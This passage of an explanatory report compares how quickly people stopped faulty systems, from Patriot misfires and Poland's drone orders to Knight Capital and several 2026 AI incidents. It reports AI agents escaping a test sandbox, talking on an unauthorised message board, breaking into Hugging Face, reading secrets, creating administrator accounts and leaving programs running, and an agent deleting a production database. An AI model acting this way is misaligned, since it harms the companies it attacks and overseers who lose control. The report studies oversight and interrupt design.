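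A person approved this shot, as on the Vincennes. The British Ministry of Defence published its findings in 2004 and blamed several factors. The stored missile description was too broad because it covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so it did not have a headquarters' wider picture of the sky.

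The ministry also concluded that if the crew had held fire a little longer, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. A call to a superior might therefore have saved the aircraft just by delaying the shot, even if the superior had no useful information. If a real missile had been approaching, the same delay could have killed the crew.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the unit's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers from standby to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had given a separate order to shoot.

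If that is right, standby had in effect been the last step requiring human approval before firing, and an order that sounded like preparation removed it. Neither setting would have fired a missile by itself, and an officer thinking only about the launchers could easily overlook the danger of combining them.

This sequence is Scharre's account, not an official finding. US Central Command publicly said the jet was lost because a Patriot unit mistook it for an Iraqi ballistic missile. That explains why the unit saw a target, but the launch could still have been either deliberate or unintended. The case is therefore weak evidence that a change of readiness has ever acted as a firing order, though it is a good reason for any crew to test what each command does in each mode.

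In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed to a problem that would remain even with well-trained crews. It reported that the 30 days of operations had involved nine engagements of ballistic missiles and 41,000 coalition aircraft flights. A system that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. Several batteries may also track the same flight, and each could misidentify it.

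### Poland's conditional order, September 2026

On 17 September 2026, during a Russian attack on western Ukraine, a fast object, probably a jet-powered drone, headed for the Polish border. Polish F-16s were already in the air, and Poland's operational commander ordered their pilots to shoot it down if it crossed.

Cezary Tomczyk, the deputy defence minister, told reporters in parliament that day that it was an order "with pre-authorisation". The pilot no longer had to confirm with the commander that the object was in range and that he could fire, according to 24Kurier's *Dron uderzył 4 km od wschodniej granicy*. European Pravda's *Міноборони Польщі про дрон РФ біля кордону* (2026) gives the same explanation, citing the Polish news site Onet.

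The object came down about four kilometres short of the border, near the Ukrainian village of Yahodyn. Prime Minister Donald Tusk spoke of a massive explosion, probably at a petrol station, while a military spokesman thought the drone had most likely crashed or been shot down. The Polish military recorded no border violation, so the condition for firing was never met.

The order used the border as its limit, and a pilot can check on a map whether an object has crossed it, whereas deciding whether an object is "hostile" takes judgement. The order also appears to have covered one incident, so nobody had to remember to cancel it later, unlike the captain's dawn order in the earlier example. It restricted only firing, so the pilots could still find the object, follow it and get into position before it crossed. Tomczyk said that Poland uses Ukrainian, American and NATO radars to see beyond the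 range of its own, which gives the commander and pilot time to prepare.

The drawback of such a condition is that the last steps must fit into the time left after the crossing. Suppose a drone flies at 500 kilometres an hour towards a target four kilometres inside Poland. It will arrive 29 seconds after crossing the border. A 30-second call to the commander would use up all of that time. Without the call, the pilot must fire and the missile must reach the drone within those 29 seconds.

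Firing sooner would mean shooting over Ukraine. Tomczyk said only NATO as a whole could agree to that, and that Poland would go no further until it did. The border condition therefore reflects a political limit as well as a military judgement about safety.

A border crossing also does not reveal what kind of aircraft it is. Tomczyk said jet drones had not made visual identification obsolete. He called identification in peacetime "absolutely necessary" because of the risk of shooting down a small civilian plane.

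Eleven days later, Tomczyk announced that Polish fighters and helicopters would be able to fire using radar data, without anyone having seen the target. His reason was that drones might now enter Polish airspace every day. Such rules normally apply only in wartime or under martial law, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *بولندا تعتمد قواعد زمن الحرب لإسقاط الطائرات الأجنبية في أجوائها*. Notes from Poland's *Poland changes rules of engagement for firing on foreign aircraft* (2026) also reported the change.

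Both changes save time, but cutting out the visual check loses information that could reveal a mistake, whereas cutting out the call to the commander loses little if he knows no more than the pilot. A jet drone is easy to distinguish from a light aircraft by its speed on radar, but a propeller-driven drone at 180 kilometres an hour flies about as fast as a small private plane. The new rule is therefore most dangerous when the target is slow, which is also when the pilot has the most time for a visual check.

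An order can cause disruption even when it leads to no shot. On 17 September, two airports halted traffic and two provinces received alerts, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 148 · Four kilometres short of Dorohusk* (2026).

### Late judgement, bad data and slow permission

| Case | Setting | Who could authorise the shot | Time available | Main cause of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | Gun on standby | The ship's own officers | 8 minutes from radar contact, about 2 from the first launch | The crew recognised the attack too late |
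| Vincennes | A person approves each shot | The captain, with his superior's agreement | 7 minutes from detection, under 1 for the final decision | False reports that nobody checked |
| Tornado | A person approves each shot | The battery's crew | About 1 minute | A wrong classification that the crew trusted |
| F/A-18 | Automatic mode with launchers on standby, in Scharre's account | Disputed, if nobody ordered the shot | Unclear | A false target, and possibly a change of readiness |
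| Poland | Fighters airborne with advance approval | The pilot, once the object crossed | Never tested | The object did not cross |

The findings do not show that people died in any of these cases because someone was waiting for permission to fire. The Stark's officers did not ask for authorisation, so quicker authorisation would probably not have saved the ship. A slower decision might have saved the Tornado. On the Vincennes, checking an altitude readout would have helped more than the admiral's approval or another minute.

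These cases are not good evidence that authorisation delay is rare or harmless. They are few, and like the AI incident database they overrepresent failures, because a crew's correct decision to hold fire leaves no wreckage and seldom leads to an inquiry.

Suppose that requiring a superior's approval prevents 19 out of 20 mistaken shots. Investigators will study the twentieth and find that approval did not prevent it. They will have no record of the other nineteen, so they may recommend dropping a rule that nearly always works. Investigations can also be biased in favour of an approval rule, because people may not notice the harm caused by a superior's slow answer.

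Fogarty's report includes a little information about encounters that did not end in disaster. It has one sentence about another American ship, the Halsey, which warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 the day before the airliner was destroyed. In one week of July 1988, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single air traffic control centre in the region, and almost all such flights crossed the Gulf unharmed. The report does not record how often American crews came close to firing on a commercial flight.

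A ship that holds its fire can still cause harm, because even a radio warning can be a wrongful interrupt. In June 1988, the American frigate Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. When the pilot turned as the ship directed, he nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. The air traffic authorities protested and the American embassy apologised.

Poland has begun to announce some of its decisions not to fire. In late November 2026, a Russian drone crossed the border and the operational commander authorised his forces to shoot it down. Defence24's *A Russian drone over Poland* reports that the drone then turned back east, and that they held fire because falling wreckage could have hurt people on the ground. A Ukrainian channel that tracks air attacks said the drone spent about eight minutes over Poland. The military did not publish its route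 or confirm how long it stayed, so outsiders cannot tell when the pilots had permission to fire or whether they had a safe shot before it turned. Three days earlier, three Russian cruise missiles had come down in Poland without injuring anyone. Prosecutors used the wreckage to trace them to a particular factory and quarter of manufacture.

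## Software and AI agent incidents and the time taken to stop them

Companies that run fast software have also had to reconstruct what their staff knew at each minute of an accident. One of the best-documented cases happened at a stockbroker and predates AI agents.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the American stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The account below comes from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

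A Knight program called SMARS took customers' orders and split each into smaller ones for the exchanges. In the days before the accident, Knight installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a later change had disconnected the counter that signalled to this code when an order was complete. On 1 August, the server received 212 customer orders and kept sending smaller orders long after the customers' orders had been filled.

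The first warnings were 97 automatic emails, which Knight's systems began sending to staff at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails named SMARS and described the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in one of the firm's accounts, so detection took little of the 45 minutes. Technicians spent the time looking for the cause while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

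The SEC's findings do not mention anyone asking for permission to disconnect SMARS. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for responding to such an incident, and that its technicians needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a faulty system. Judgement therefore seems to have been the longest step. But some of that time may have been due to doubt about who had the authority to act. SMARS handled about 1% of all trading in listed American shares, and a technician who was unsure whether he was allowed to shut it down might well have kept looking for a cause instead.

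Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes. Suppose that a mistaken shutdown would have cost $10 million, that there was an even chance of a real fault, and that a review would have caught 90% of false alarms. With those invented figures, the break-even formula makes a review worthwhile only if it took less than 53 seconds. Stopping first and diagnosing later would have been much cheaper, although it would not have undone the trades already made. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion.

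Elsewhere in Knight, one trading group used strategies that shut down automatically when their losses or gains passed a limit. The account that took on the unwanted positions on 1 August had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit might have stopped the trading almost at once.

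Knight instead had a monitoring screen that raised no alarms, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. A person watching the screen had to remember each account's limit to notice that the account had exceeded it.

### The automatic limits that market rules require

Knight was already under a legal duty to have automatic limits. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block two kinds of order:

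- orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold;
- orders that are clearly mistaken, because their price or size is outside set limits or because they duplicate earlier ones.

The firm chooses the thresholds. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

A limit of this kind is an automatic interrupt, and it would have suited Knight because it works without anyone finding the cause of a problem. However, an unusually busy day can trigger it as well as a fault. The SEC's order gives no figures on how often such limits block legitimate trades, so it doesn't show what threshold would have been best.

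Knight lacked a working interrupt despite the rule. Its compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that each one worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm responded by making that system stop quoting prices after a trade, but did not ask whether its other systems needed a similar change.

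Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm lost in the accident, so it added little to its incentive to stop such failures faster.

### An email agent and a deleted database

Two smaller cases from 2026 involve AI agents. In the first, a researcher at Meta reportedly could not stop an agent that was working through her email, because she was trying to do it from her phone. She owned the agent, so she needed nobody's permission, and she had already noticed the problem and decided what to do. The stop command failed in transmission, so changing who may order a stop would not have helped. If an agent can be stopped only from the computer running it, its owner cannot stop it when she is away from that computer.

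In the second case, an agent reportedly deleted the production database (the live data that customers use) of a company called PocketOS within seconds. Any interrupt that required human authorisation would probably have been too slow. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who were already looking at the screen needed a median of 16 seconds to answer even the shortest approval prompt. Someone doing other work would first have had to notice that something was wrong.

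Pre-authorisation would not have helped in the PocketOS case, because the delay it removes played no part. The useful controls all act before the deletion starts. The company could have required approval for deletions or given the agent a password that did not allow them. An automatic limit on the number of files deleted might not have helped, because one command can remove a whole database.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

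A much larger incident lasted for weeks. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

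Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026. The repository in the table is the internal service that agents installed software from and used as their message board.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Communicated through the repository, which they had compromised | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
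| 4–5 July | Overloaded the repository until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise and took the repository offline |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained internal data from Hugging Face | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing its source |
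| 19 July, 12:03 | Were attacking OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion |

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, covering four and a half days from 9 July, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That is an average of one action every 22 seconds, which is fast for a human intruder but slow for a computer. The agents did a lot of damage because there were hundreds of them and they kept working through the weekend.

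The agents reached the internet more than three days before they obtained their first internal data from Hugging Face. Someone at OpenAI who knew what was happening could have taken an hour to find a manager and still prevented the break-in.

### How Hugging Face stopped the intrusion

The break-in began on Saturday. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", but did not give an exact time. If that means Monday or later, the company detected it at least 43 hours after the first leak of internal data. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

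Once staff knew about the intrusion, they could respond to it without knowing who was behind it. They closed the flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords. They needed nobody else's agreement because all of this work was on their own systems.

Hugging Face staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's log, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not tell a company investigating an attack from one carrying it out. Hugging Face switched to a model that it could run on its own computers. It does not say how much time it lost, and it reports that the AI analysis took hours where such work usually takes days. Still, a safeguard on one system slowed the response to another, and the company now advises others to have a model of their own ready beforehand.

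It is also uncertain how much of the attack Hugging Face ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs finished early on 12 July, for reasons they could not determine, and that traffic on the message board fell sharply towards the end of 13 July. Some agents may have stopped because their tests were over. Agents were still copying Hugging Face's source code in the first hour of 13 July, so the attack had not ended on its own by then.

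Anything Hugging Face stopped was only on its own systems. Six days after the last recovered action, agents in the same kind of test were breaking into OpenAI's internal systems.

### How OpenAI missed its own agents

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report showed that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

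In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and accessing the internet when it was not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the repository to communicate. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

In this case, detection and attribution both worked two weeks before the break-in, but judgement failed. A mistaken pause would have done little harm, since the test served no customers and OpenAI could have run it again. Under the break-even model, that is a strong reason to pause first and investigate afterwards.

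Stopping that one test might not have been enough. On 5 July, OpenAI took the repository offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight that night. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. They had treated a faulty piece of software as the problem and restarted the agents once they had repaired it.

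The last alert came on 19 July, when the monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an internal store and created an administrator account for themselves. One of them completed its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the tests.

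Even then, nobody at OpenAI connected these agents with Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion affected its data. The link emerged on 20 July, after responders found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because someone had used them in the attack.

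### Whether anyone was waiting for permission

The delay seems to have come from detecting and attributing the attack rather than from waiting for permission. Hugging Face was unaware of the intrusion for most of a weekend. From 16 to 19 July, OpenAI could read Hugging Face's public account of the attack but did not connect it with its own tests.

It fits 27 June less well, because OpenAI had already traced the activity to its test. The report says that on-call staff "advised" against stopping, but not who had asked them, whether anyone disagreed, or who would have made the final decision. If a responder wanted to stop the test and the on-call staff talked them out of it, the approval step prevented the interrupt rather than delaying it. A responder authorised in advance might then have stopped the test, or might have reached the same wrong conclusion alone.

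It is also unclear what took up the five and a half hours on 19 July. OpenAI says that at first nothing connected the alert with Hugging Face, and that staff later traced it to ExploitGym. Tracing it may have taken most of the time. But the report does not record when anyone identified the test, asked to stop it or received an answer, so the total could include an hour of waiting for approval.

OpenAI's planned changes suggest that authority to stop a test was at least unclear. The company intends to "clarify decision rights" for pausing or ending activity in such incidents, and says the people it alerts can now end an experiment.

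No outsider has tested any of these explanations. Wijk and colleagues looked almost entirely at the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's investigation was outside their remit. The account of what staff knew and decided is therefore OpenAI's description of its own mistakes. It has some credibility because much of it embarrasses the company, but it was written by a company that may face legal claims over the attack.

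### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most important change is that those staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under the new rule, an unexplained test stops unless someone makes a case for letting it run, which reverses the default in place on 27 June. The rule also means that staff should stop the activity, whereas pre-authorisation would only permit them to. The officers of the Stark had permission to fire but did not, partly because nobody expected them to.

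OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically, without human authorisation, if the people it alerts do not respond within a short period. This could matter a good deal because 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, although OpenAI does not say that staffing played any part.

If staff had followed the 30-minute rule on 19 July, they would have paused the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But staff can pause "the relevant activity" only if they know what it is, and at first nobody had traced the alert to a test. They would have had to stop everything that could have caused the alert or quickly find the right test. OpenAI is building a tool to halt tests across the company by type, which should help once staff know which type to choose.

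OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI tuned its reviews knowing what the agents had done. An alert is also only the first step, as the events of 27 June showed. OpenAI has not published how many false alarms the system raises. If there are many, staff could pause a lot of harmless research or learn to declare alarms false before the half-hour is up.

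After the tests were stopped on 19 July, responders still had to shut down six programs that the agents had started and remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, which they did in the first hours of 20 July. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version of a model from the family. The last known halt came ten days after the first, and permission to stop could not have shortened the search for models that staff did not know were running.

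### Access to Australia's Medicare system

In another incident, months reportedly passed between access to Australia's Medicare system and notice to the Australian government. That interval includes the time taken to discover the access, trace it and decide to tell the government, so it does not show that detection was slow. The decision to tell the government is also separate from stopping an agent, and the access itself may have ended within minutes.

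Until the government knows about an incident, it cannot change its passwords or look for other damage, so a late notice takes away the victim's chance to interrupt whatever is still going on. Hugging Face did not need a notice because it found the intrusion itself.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In the Fable 5 case, the stop was quick and the restart took most of the time. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model to the public, the US Commerce Department issued an order barring access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. According to the headline of a 13 June Axios article cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. A headline is weak evidence, and the 90 minutes is a deadline that doesn't show how long the shutdown took.

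The government's reason was that someone had demonstrated a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government did not publish its order or a specific finding about national security, so outsiders cannot judge whether the order was a wrongful interrupt.

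The order was quick partly because it required little proof. Anthropic also did not have to find the system, since a company knows where it runs its own product. Mythos 5, a less restricted version of Fable 5, had gone only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. But withdrawing both models from everyone took away a tool these organisations were using for protection.

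The staged return ended on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the method that prompted the order. If the company did comply within 90 minutes, restarting took about 300 times as long as stopping. Perez approves of tying the restart to evidence that the problem was fixed, which he says most rules on stopping AI leave out. OpenAI did something similar too hastily on 5 July, fixing the flaws it had found and restarting its tests within two days. But each day of the Fable 5 suspension hurt users who had done nothing wrong, and a long restart gives officials and companies a reason to hesitate before the next stop.

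### Which cases pre-authorisation would have helped

The "longest step" in the table is the one that took the most time, judging by the available accounts. It is one of the six steps of an interrupt where those apply.

| Case | Time taken | Longest step | Would pre-authorisation have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | About 45 minutes from the market opening to the halt | Judgement | Yes, with a clear rule on when to disconnect |
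| Email agent | Not established | Transmission | No, the owner already had authority |
| PocketOS | Seconds | None, as the deletion finished too soon | No |
| Hugging Face's response | Probably at least 43 hours from first leak to detection | Detection | No |
| OpenAI, 27 June | No halt | Judgement | Possibly, with a duty to pause when in doubt |
| OpenAI, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes from alert to first halt | Probably tracing the alert to a test | Possibly, by an unknown amount |
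| Medicare | Months from access to notice | Not established | Not established |
| Fable 5 | Reportedly 90 minutes allowed for the halt, then 19 days to full restoration | Restarting | No |

There is no record in any of these cases of someone asking for permission to stop a system and waiting for the answer. Knight is still the clearest case for advance authority. An instruction such as "disconnect SMARS if this account passes $2 million" would have given the technicians permission, but its main benefit would have been to let them act before they understood the fault. General permission to disconnect SMARS whenever they thought it necessary would have left them with the same difficult judgement, and they might still have taken 45 minutes to stop it.
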